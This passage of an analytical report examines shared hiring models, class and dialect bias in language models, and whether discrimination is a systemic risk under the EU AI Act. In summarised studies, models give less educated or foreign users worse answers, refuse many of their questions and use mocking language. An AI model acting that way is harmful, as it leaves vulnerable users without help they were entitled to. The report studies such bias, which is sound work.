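Here *r*₁ is the share of applicants whom the first employer rejects, *r*₂ the share whom the second rejects, and so on. Multiplying these rates gives the share of applicants whom every employer would reject if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means that the employers all reject the same applicants as often as chance would predict, and a higher number means that they do so more often.

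Suppose ten employers each reject 20% of the same million applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The table compares this with other arrangements in which each employer still rejects 20%.

| Arrangement | Applicants whom all ten reject | H |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent decisions | 0.1 | 1 |
| Two independent models, each serving five employers | 40,000 | About 390,000 |
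| No shared model, but 50,000 applicants lack a licence that every job requires | 50,000 | About 490,000 |
| One shared model with the same criteria and cut-off | 200,000 | About 1,950,000 |

The employers send two million rejections in every row. If the employers decide independently, a typical applicant gets about two rejections and eight interviews. If they all use one model, 800,000 people get ten interviews each and 200,000 get none. The second distribution is much worse because a person's tenth interview is worth far less to them than their first.

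No protected group has to be over-represented among the 200,000 rejected applicants. If half the applicants are women, the model might reject 100,000 women and 100,000 men, and a test for sex discrimination would not detect any. The same could be true of ethnic origin, age and disability.

In the licence example, H is nearly half a million although nobody did anything wrong, so a high H does not prove unfairness. Bommasani and colleagues note that every law firm may reject someone who never passed the bar exam. H can also be misleading about scale. If each employer rejected 60% of applicants, one shared model would exclude 600,000 people, three times as many as in the table, but H would be only about 99. Anyone who reports H should therefore also report the number of people excluded.

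The 2022 paper tested the measure on standard datasets, counting a wrong prediction as a failure. In one experiment with US census records, three models predicted whether people had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models tended to be wrong about the same individuals more often than chance would predict. But H stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared racial groups. An auditor who looked only at race would have missed most of the effect.

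Training several models on the same records generally made their failures overlap more, while their overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Building models on the same large pre-trained model, the forerunner of today's general-purpose models, had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, the failures of models built on a shared base overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch on the photographs. The method of adapting the base model also mattered, so products built on the same model do not necessarily reject the same people.

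### Four million real job applications

The best evidence on real applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The games measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and the researchers assume that employers usually rejected these.

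Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. Both figures are higher than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers, so most of the overlap came from different models that gave similar assessments.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its other models, and got usable results for 939 of them. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of the 495 models, so the monoculture excluded no one completely. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

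The study compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment coincided about as often as expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess of coinciding rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age. Real applicants differ in ability, and capable people do better with most employers, whatever software those employers use. The study had no independent information on applicants' quality, so its results do not show how much of the excess came from the shared vendor and how much from differences between applicants.

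The pymetrics system also, unusually, stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, which would make that person's outcomes more alike across applications. Someone who played badly because of a headache would carry the result into every application for most of a year, whereas they could rewrite a CV between applications.

The same data contain evidence of ordinary group disadvantage. In about 11% of positions, the gap between Black applicants and the most successful racial group was large enough to attract scrutiny under US guidelines. These gaps disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that not everyone who is rejected everywhere will fit a pattern based on legally protected characteristics, so agencies that investigate only those characteristics will miss some cases.

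### Whether more models would help

Evidence on language models comes from simulations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms with the same job description that used language models to choose whom to interview. Far more applicants got no interview when all the firms used one model than when they used different ones. When the firms used several models from the same company, or all used the latest models, exclusion was only somewhat higher than with a random mix. The simulation did not account for whether the excluded applicants suited the job. Still, it suggests that the risk of exclusion is greatest when many employers use exactly the same model, and that using different models, even from the same company, would reduce it considerably.

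Creel and Hellman propose a remedy that works within a single product. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. The software could pick one at random for each decision, so that a person whom one model misjudges would get a fair chance the next time. Employers would lose little accuracy.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) gives a reason for caution. It compared sets of about equally good models that select patients for scarce places. In one test, there were places for 10% of patients, while 19% qualified. When the models differed only in the order in which they saw their training data, all of them rejected the same 51% of the qualified patients. When they used different kinds of information about the patients, that share fell to 18%. With places for half of all patients, the share rejected by every model was below 3% in both cases.

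Choosing at random among near-identical models would therefore do little to help an applicant whose score they all lower, especially when jobs are scarce. She would have a better chance with a model that is not given her browser or address.

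## How language models treat people whom the law does not protect

Researchers have tested language models on cases like that of the invented woman in the hostel. They typically give a model several versions of the same patient or applicant that differ only in a sign of income, housing, schooling or dialect, and compare the answers. The results are more mixed than one might expect from the dispute over the Code. Some models disadvantage people who seem poor, some favour them, and some mostly refuse to choose.

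These experiments measure three harms. Models can make worse decisions about poor people, as in the hostel case. They can give worse service to poor people who use them, for example by getting more facts wrong for someone who left school early. They can also portray people in demeaning ways, which can hurt even when nobody is making a decision.

### Patients with different incomes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked nine models for advice on 1,000 emergency department cases. According to a statement by their medical school, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds and identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for high-income patients, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests.

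*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the study, reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for homeless patients than for the reference group. Neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported these differences, although a doctor might have good reasons to treat a homeless patient differently, since it is hard to recover from an operation in a hostel.

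A low income led to fewer tests, while homelessness led to more treatment. A provider that averaged the results for low-income and homeless people under the single label "poor people" might find hardly any bias.

The patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for the number of comparisons, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They are not necessarily large, because with 1.7 million answers even a gap of about one percentage point can be statistically significant. Mount Sinai describes the models as changing their decisions only "occasionally".

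### College applicants who gain from being poor

College admissions provide the best counterexample. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 fictional applicants whose incomes, grades and test scores were correlated roughly as they are in the United States. Four small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, acted as admissions officers for 60 American colleges and answered only "admit" or "reject". Llama rejected nearly everyone. The other three favoured poorer applicants, even over richer ones with similar academic records.

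The clearest sign of poverty was a waiver of the application fee, which colleges grant to students from low-income families. When the instructions did not state the college's exact acceptance rate, a waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, depending on the model. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission without the waiver would have a 32% to 59% chance with it.

Postcodes had the opposite effect, but a much weaker one. When postcodes were divided into fifths by income, each step up to a richer fifth raised the odds by 3% to 8%, with everything else equal. Moving the same applicant from the poorest fifth to the richest would raise a 20% chance to between 22% and 25%.

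The models therefore favoured applicants whose hardship was explicit and slightly penalised those whose postcode only hinted at it. A hostel address is hard to classify because it is part of an address, like a postcode, but also makes the applicant's hardship explicit.

I would be wrong to assume that employers' software shows the same sympathy.

 American colleges often try to give applicants credit for overcoming hardship, and the models' training text presumably reflects this. Few warehouses recruit that way.

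### Choosing between social classes

*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered 240 questions that asked it to choose between people of two social classes with almost no other information. One question asks which of two people should get a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing. Two researchers independently judged whether each answer was biased.

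Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one biased answer out of 240, while Mistral's small model gave 81. The two OpenAI models gave biased answers 5% to 7% of the time. Across all the models, about 25% of answers about lifestyle were biased, compared with 2% about education and 0.3% about crime.

Choosing either class could count as bias, so these rates do not show that poor people were treated worse. The highest rate for any reported pair, 19%, came from comparing upper-class with upper-middle-class people, neither of whom is poor. Comparing upper-class with working-class people gave a rate of 11%. These figures don't fit Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that bias is strongest between distant classes.

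The low rates for Anthropic's models are also less reassuring than they look, because these models refused to choose more than 80% of the time. Refusing is a good response when a model is asked directly whether the posh candidate should get the job, but software that scores CVs doesn't prompt a model that way. Kumar and colleagues report that indirect signs of class, such as a person's neighbourhood, could produce biased answers without triggering a refusal.

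### Worse answers for less educated users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether language models answer differently when a short biography of the user precedes the question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 model answered 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 about science and 817 about common misconceptions, with and without the biography.

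On the misconception questions, all three models did worse for less educated users, but the users' biographies were close to caricature. "Jimmy", from a small town in Texas, drops his g's, whittles wood and says he "ain't got much book learnin'". A model might have been imitating Jimmy or responding to his grammar rather than to his level of education.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore ran a more careful test with pairs of biographies that had very similar language and identical hobbies but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly.

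| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4 treated everyone about equally. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and it gave the less educated American better answers than the more educated one. Only Claude did consistently worse for less educated people, slightly worse for the American and much worse for the Iranian. A test that varied only education among Americans, or only nationality among educated people, would have missed most of the problem.

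In the main experiments, Claude also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4% of questions without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users. In one reply, Claude said that it "speaks in simple, broken English".

Real users rarely introduce themselves the way Jimmy does. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to chatbots. Prompts from people near the bottom of the ladder averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for those near the top. People of lower status also used slightly more concrete language and were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you".

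A model could use these differences to guess a person's class, but not very accurately. A simple program that guessed people's class from their prompts scored 39 out of 100 on a standard measure, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. Bassignana and colleagues did not test whether chatbots gave poorer people worse answers. In their survey, poorer people used chatbots less often, so any bad answers might harm fewer of them.

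### From African American English to Bavarian

The best-known experiment on indirect signs of identity tested how language models respond to dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that linguists had long used on human listeners. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. In the stricter version, the paired texts had the same meaning. For example, one began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy".

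The researchers then had the model complete a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured the probability of various adjectives. The association between an adjective *x* and the dialect is roughly

average of log [P(*x* after the dialect text) ÷ P(*x* after the standard text)]

A result of zero means the dialect makes no difference. If the probability of "lazy" were 0.3% after the dialect text and 0.2% after the standard text, the ratio would be 1.5 and its natural logarithm about 0.4, so the dialect would make "lazy" more likely.

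Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 associated speakers of African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked it directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant".

The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers more often with jobs such as cook or guard, and less often with more prestigious jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. When the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers to death. Because no sensible court would decide a case this way, the trials are evidence of prejudice in the models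 but don't predict real verdicts.

Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this covert prejudice. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, improved how the models openly described African Americans but had no clear effect on the covert associations.

Later experiments found similar prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, scoring each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap between paired tweets with Cohen's *d*, the average difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

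When the models rated each tweet separately, the gap for "articulation" was medium (*d* between 0.59 and 0.69), while the gap for "determination" was below 0.2. The gaps were generally larger when the models compared tweets side by side, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average *d* rose by 52%. This matters for recruitment, where software may rank applicants against each other. However, the models rated the tweets and not their authors, so a low score for "sophistication" may partly reflect informal writing.

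*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) found the same kind of prejudice against dialects spoken in the EU, where the Code applies. The study compared sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German. All the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions.

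Naming the dialect made the bias worse in the German study and for two of the three models in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test. Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming African Americans produced more flattering answers. These results are compatible because the first two studies named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. Developers may have trained their models to produce polite answers about African Americans but not about people who speak Bavarian.

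### Which of these harms could be illegal

EU equality law can prohibit unequal treatment based on an unprotected trait if the trait is a proxy for a protected one, the treatment occurs in a field the law covers, and there is no good justification for it. The table applies this test to the main findings as if they had occurred in the EU. National laws may prohibit more.

| Finding | Possible protected characteristic | Could it be illegal under the equality directives? |
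|---|---|---|
| Fewer scans for low-income patients | Ethnic origin, if minorities are poorer | Yes, if the hospital cannot justify it |
| Worse jobs for speakers of an ethnic minority's dialect | Ethnic origin | Yes, possibly as direct discrimination |
| Worse jobs for speakers of Bavarian | Probably none | Probably not |
| Worse answers for a less educated Iranian | Ethnic origin | Possibly, since a consumer chatbot is a service |
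| Worse answers for less educated people generally | None, unless education tracks ethnic origin | Usually not |
| Demeaning descriptions in generated stories | Ethnic origin, in some cases | Usually not, because stories fall outside the fields |

The same behaviour can therefore be legal or illegal depending on whom it harms. A Bavarian and a member of an ethnic minority might lose the same job because the same model rates their speech as unsophisticated, but probably only the member of the minority could rely on the directives.

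Models also associate class with ethnic origin. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to state the socio-economic status of imaginary people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Black people as lower-class in 12% of its answers, compared with 4% for White people and none for other racial groups. A model that infers class from race may also infer race from signs of poverty. If it then treated people worse because of those signs, this would look like class bias in a test but might legally be ethnic discrimination.

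Some of the harm to protected groups may be legal too. Omar and colleagues found a sixfold to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients, and none of the four main equality directives prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation in healthcare.

### Is class bias as large as bias by protected characteristics?

Answering this requires tests that vary both kinds of trait, and there are few of them. In the emergency cases, the largest disparity appears to be the excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. But homeless patients, like Black patients, were among the groups whose treatment changed most noticeably, and income affected access to scans.

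*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, varied patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. Income, insurance, sex and ethnicity were among the main sources of bias, while education mattered less often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that less education slightly reduced Claude's accuracy for American users, while Iranian origin made no clear difference for educated users. Education, the unprotected trait, had the larger effect by itself, but being both less educated and Iranian reduced accuracy far more than either trait alone.

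Class bias therefore seems broadly similar in size to bias on protected characteristics in these tests, sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. A provider that dealt only with race and sex would still leave more than a minor problem. The evidence is too limited to rank the two kinds of bias, especially for jobs, where none of these experiments varied both poverty and a protected characteristic on the same CVs.

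Comparing results from different experiments would be misleading, because they gave the models different amounts of relevant information. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models on CVs, which contained plenty of relevant information, and found that the largest gap between men and women was 5.8 percentage points, in favour of women. *SocioEval* used questions that contained almost no information except class, and 34% of the answers from Mistral's small model were biased.

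### Do more capable models show less bias?

Bias that people can easily spot has probably shrunk, and in some cases it has reversed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured White applicants and the only one that clearly favoured men. The newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap between men and women and a relatively weak preference for Black applicants.

The results are worse for indirect signs, such as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found more covert prejudice in larger models, and the later dialect studies still found it in newer ones. When Kondapally and colleagues compared models side by side, the gaps were largest for DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than the Llama model they tested. This is consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' finding, but the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

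*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) likewise found that two recent open models responded differently to users who stated their ethnic identity than to users who merely wrote in a dialect. Safety training seems to work better when people state their identity than when their writing only hints at it.

The evidence on class shows no clear trend with model size. In *SocioEval*, the smaller Claude model gave slightly fewer biased answers than the larger one, whereas Mistral's smaller model gave more. The differences between developers were much greater than those within either family. In the test of education, GPT-4 treated users almost equally, while Claude 3 Opus, a model of similar ability, did not. Bias appears to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

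There is no good basis for expecting class bias to disappear as models improve, or for saying that it generally grows. None of these experiments tested the most capable models of late 2026. Finding out how class bias changes would require running the same test on several generations of models from the same developers.

### From test prompts to real applicants

Laboratory tests can exaggerate harm because they often force a choice that a real user would never request, or make a person's background obvious. In practice, a deployer might remove addresses, and a doctor might ignore a bad recommendation. The real prompts in *The AI Gap* contained much weaker signs of class than the biography of Jimmy from Texas. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that chatbots with memory of earlier conversations could gradually collect stronger signs.

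The tests can also underestimate harm. Models showed much less dialect bias when they rated tweets separately than when they compared them. A model that refuses to choose between "a working-class person" and "an upper-class person" may still favour one class when it scores two full CVs.

Most of the evidence is also American or in English. Fee waivers mean little to a European employer, and a model that has learned American attitudes to poverty may respond differently to a hostel in Lyon than to one in the United States. Of these experiments, only the German dialect study used an official EU language other than English.

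The experiments are therefore good evidence that models can react to signs of class, but they are a poor guide to how many people lose jobs, treatment or useful advice as a result. The staffing agency could learn more about its own software by running a paired test on its old applications and counting how many applicants would have lost interviews.

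## When does discrimination become a systemic risk?

Under the final Code, a provider whose newest model rates people lower for having a hostel address could stop assessing the problem on the grounds that older, weaker models have it too.

The experts who drafted the Code shortened the mandatory list in March 2025. In the European Commission's third draft, they said they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws or other parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. They did not say which of these reasons applied to discrimination.

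### The argument from specificity

The provider's argument has three steps:

1. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models.
2. Weaker models discriminate too.
3. Discrimination is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is not a systemic risk.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter support the first step. In their July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they call specificity "the core component" of the Act's definition and write that the risk must be "specific to capabilities that match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. They were explaining why they expected the rules to cover so few providers, and did not discuss discrimination.

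The argument makes some practical sense. If 200 models are biased against people with hostel addresses, making five companies remove the bias leaves 195 models unchanged, and a staffing agency can switch to one of those. But if only five models can help someone design a virus, the companies behind them control the danger.

Unlike the March draft, the final Code includes a model's reach in its list of characteristics, but only as a contributing one. Even enormous reach therefore can't make up for a lack of specificity.

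### Does every risk have to be specific?

In late March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, accused the drafters of confusing which models the rules cover with which risks the providers of those models must assess. They argued that capabilities matter only in deciding whether the rules cover a model, and that the provider of a covered model must assess all its systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. They wrote that making some of these assessments voluntary "was never the intention".

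The signatories included the European Parliament's lead negotiator, members of four political groups, and the former Spanish minister who had represented the national governments, so the letter is good evidence of what many negotiators meant. But courts interpret the text that lawmakers adopted, and Article 3(65) requires the *risk* to be specific to high-impact capabilities. It isn't enough for the model to have them. The letter quotes later parts of this definition but not the words about specificity.

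The negotiators have a better argument in Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The Commission might designate a cheap model with modest capabilities because of its reach. If every systemic risk had to be specific to frontier capabilities, the provider would have to assess systemic risks but might have none to assess, which lawmakers presumably didn't intend.

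*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the real example of DeepSeek's R1. Based on its developer's statements, R1 fell below the Act's computing threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it because of its many users. This example is less clear-cut than the imaginary one because the paper also describes R1 as about as powerful as some of the most advanced models.

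*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points to other parts of the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and the Commission may write its own rules if technical standards neglect those rights. CDT finds it perplexing that a standard could fail for neglecting fundamental rights but the Code could not. These provisions show that lawmakers wanted the rules on general-purpose models to protect fundamental rights, but not that every harm to those rights is systemic, since a reportable incident may affect a single person.

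CDT also points out that, under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with reach as well as with capabilities. But the definition mentions reach only as one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

### What Recital 110 adds

Recital 110 mentions "harmful bias and discrimination", so if the first two steps of the argument imply that discrimination can never be a systemic risk, one of them probably rests on a misreading of the Act.

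A defender of the argument could reply that this phrase comes from a passage about risks that "international approaches" have identified. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, lawmakers deliberately took nearly all of the recital from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary international code for developers of advanced AI. The code was not based on the AI Act's definition, so its list of risks may not fit it perfectly.

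But the recital also mentions "discriminatory content" earlier, in a passage that directly states what systemic risks include. And the Hiroshima Code refers to models that cause harmful bias and discrimination "or lead to violation" of the law. The "or" suggests that, under the Code, bias can be harmful without being illegal.

The recital is therefore strong evidence that discrimination can be a systemic risk, though not that it always is. The critics agree on this, but they are not independent of each other. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT, Caroli advised Benifei in the European Parliament for ten years, and Harris signed the civil society letter that CDT published. That letter relies on the negotiators' letter for its reading of the definition.

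### Three readings of "specific"

The argument's second step, that weaker models also discriminate, matters only if "specific" means "exclusive". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three possible meanings of "specific". The table applies them to discrimination and to cyberattacks, which are on the Code's mandatory list.

| What "specific" could mean | Do cyberattacks qualify? | Does discrimination qualify? |
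|---|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | No, since older models can also help attackers | No |
| The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of this risk | Yes, if they help attackers much more | Only if they cause significantly more of it |
| The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models share it | Yes | Yes |

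Hacker and colleagues conclude that the middle reading is correct, though they would prefer the broadest one, in the bottom row. The Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, which are both matters of degree. The broadest reading fits badly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power. It also conflicts with Commission guidelines that treat these capabilities as going beyond ordinary text generation.

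If they are right, the argument from specificity fails as it stands. Only the strictest reading would exclude discrimination as a systemic risk because weaker models also discriminate, and that reading would exclude cyberattacks too. A provider that wants to exclude discrimination has to show that its advanced model poses roughly the same risk as weaker ones.

The drafters may not have applied the test evenly either. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that harmful manipulation should become optional too. It said that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended heavily on the finished product, and was already covered by another part of the Act. People give much the same reasons for leaving out discrimination, but the drafters kept manipulation on the mandatory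 list.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also found no convincing evidence in its comments, *EU AI Act* (2025), that state-of-the-art performance plays a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms. The company wanted a shorter mandatory list, so it was not asking for discrimination to be put back on it.

The drafters could answer that a more capable model is probably better at manipulating someone over a long conversation, but not necessarily more biased. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on evidence about how bias changes as models improve.

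### Do more advanced models cause more discrimination?

CDT argues that bias can increase as models improve, citing the finding that larger models showed more covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. This finding shows that bias does not always shrink with better models, but one study of one dialect cannot establish a general trend.

Hacker and colleagues reviewed more of the literature and found mixed results. Training methods can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They write that the quantitative evidence supports the conclusion that discrimination risks "may increase with model advancement", but they later call the findings on size and bias mixed, which seems fairer.

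Their better argument is that people use advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so a newer model can do more harm even if it is less prejudiced. Suppose an old model scores 200,000 job applications a year and a new one scores 20 million, and 1% of the applications in each case give a hostel address. The old model takes a full point off these applications, and 20% of the applicants, or 400 people, miss out on an interview as a result. The new model takes off only half a point, and 10% miss out, but that is 20,000 people.

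| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a hostel address | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Share that lose an interview | 20% | 10% |
| Interviews lost | 400 | 20,000 |

The new model does half as much harm per application but causes people to lose 50 times as many interviews. Under the middle reading of "specific", this increase could be enough for the risk to qualify, provided that employers adopted the model because of its advanced capabilities. If they adopted it because it was cheap or came free with their office software, the extra harm comes only from the model's wider use.

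This is a serious weakness in the argument. Scoring CVs is fairly easy for a language model, so a firm with thousands to process has good reason to buy a small, cheap model. The most advanced models may do more of their harm in other tasks, such as running a whole recruitment process as agents and deciding whom to contact. Nobody can settle this in general, but a provider could compare its own models using the same paired tests and its records of how customers use each one.

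Even a sound comparison can give an odd result. Hacker and colleagues accept that, under the middle reading, a risk does not count if it is about equally high in weaker models, however high that is. They also describe a "moving target problem". A model that is among the most advanced this year may not be next year. Its risks may then stop counting as systemic, even though they have not changed and the woman in the hostel would still get five out of ten.

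One proposal is to change the Act so that it defines systemic risk without referring to the most advanced models, and separately states which providers have duties. Lawmakers could still exempt small companies or providers of weak models to save them money. This seems the cleanest solution, because whether a risk to people in hostels counts as systemic would no longer depend on which other models were on the market.

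### Four criteria from the study of financial crises

In finance, systemic risk means roughly that an entire system may break down, and not just one part of it. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures set off others across the financial system. Hacker and colleagues draw on this history, and on definitions from nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, to propose four criteria for AI:

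- **Scale and scope:** the harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage goes beyond the sum of what individuals suffer, for example because an institution stops working properly.
- **Irreversibility:** the harm lasts and may be impossible to undo.
- **Complexity:** connections between the parts let the harm spread in ways that are hard to predict.

They conclude that large-scale discrimination meets all four. It can affect "substantial portions of protected groups across the Union" through millions of interactions. Disadvantages in work, housing and credit compound one another and eventually change society and politics. Stereotypes connect these areas, so harm in one spreads to the others. A company cannot undo years of exclusion by apologising or updating its model.

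This is a plausible account of how discrimination could become systemic, but it includes no thresholds, measurements, or rule for deciding cases that meet only two or three of the criteria.

The hostel case meets the scale criterion if many employers use the model. It also meets the complexity criterion, because a rejection for one job leaves a gap in the woman's CV that harms her next application. Whether it meets the irreversibility criterion is less clear. A provider could remove the penalty in an afternoon, but she would not get back the years she had spent out of work.

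Collective harm is the hardest to show. If 20,000 people each lose an interview, that may be only 20,000 individual harms. The harm would become collective if hostel residents stopped applying for jobs because they expected rejection, or if employers concluded from the resulting statistics that people in hostels don't want to work.

The Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact that can spread at scale, but not a collapse. In a financial crisis, the banking system stops doing its job, whereas a labour market that shuts out people in hostels may run smoothly for everyone else. Discrimination is often stable, which is part of what is wrong with it. This difference weakens the analogy with finance more than the case for treating discrimination as systemic.

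The Act requires the impact to be on the "Union market", a phrase Hacker and colleagues would like lawmakers to delete. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only economic effects. Discrimination does have economic effects, because it keeps capable people out of suitable jobs and restricts their access to credit. But if the victims belong to a small group, the economic loss may be tiny even when the injustice is severe. Hacker and colleagues therefore prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are among the rules that make up the market.

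They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risks arise: within a single model, across several models, in interactions between models and online platforms, and in interactions between models and institutions such as the police. If ten agencies use one model, its provider can find and remove the hostel penalty. If they use ten models that learned the same prejudice from similar text, the applicant suffers just as much, but no provider sees more than a tenth of the problem. Article 55 makes each provider responsible for its own model, so assessing models one at a time could miss this kind of exclusion.

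### Their definition stays with protected characteristics

Hacker and colleagues define discrimination at scale as systematic differential treatment "based on protected characteristics", although none of their four criteria for a systemic risk restricts who the victims can be. The hostel case can therefore meet the criteria and still fall outside the definition.

They don't argue for this limit, which may just be how lawyers usually describe discrimination. Elsewhere they write more loosely of "marginalized groups", which would normally include homeless people.

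Their definition is still broader than "illegal discrimination" because it does not require anyone to break the law. One of their examples is facial recognition that works poorly on darker skin, which may be legal or illegal depending on where someone uses it.

### What "large-scale" should measure

The Code's first two drafts covered only "large-scale" discrimination. The final text does not use that term for discrimination, but the Act still requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact that can spread at scale. A provider therefore has to decide how much discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

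Suppose one model wrongs every member of a minority of 50,000 people, and another lowers the chance of getting an interview by one percentage point in a group of 100 million, so that a million people lose an interview. The table also includes a version of the hostel case with invented figures, and uses an assumed EU population of 450 million.

| Case | Size of group | People who lose out | Share of EU population | Share of group |
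|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small minority | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Hostel residents | 400,000 | 100,000 | 0.02% | 25% |
| Large group | 100 million | 1 million | 0.22% | 1% |

A provider that ranks groups by how many people lose out would put the large group first and the small minority last, and might never get to the minority. Ranking them by the share of each group that loses out would reverse the order.

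Counting the people affected is well justified, since each person who loses an interview matters equally, whatever group they belong to. But a count doesn't measure the effect on a community when none of its members can get an interview. Nearly everyone in the large group still knows people who found work in the normal way, while nobody in the small minority does. Parents in the minority may have no contacts to help their children find a job, and the whole group may become poorer. Hacker and colleagues describe this kind of collective harm.

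Rates have the opposite problem. If a model wrongs all ten speakers of a dying dialect, the rate is 100%, but few people would call that a systemic risk to the EU. Neither rates nor counts measure how much people lose, and losing a job is worse than getting a slightly less helpful answer from a chatbot.

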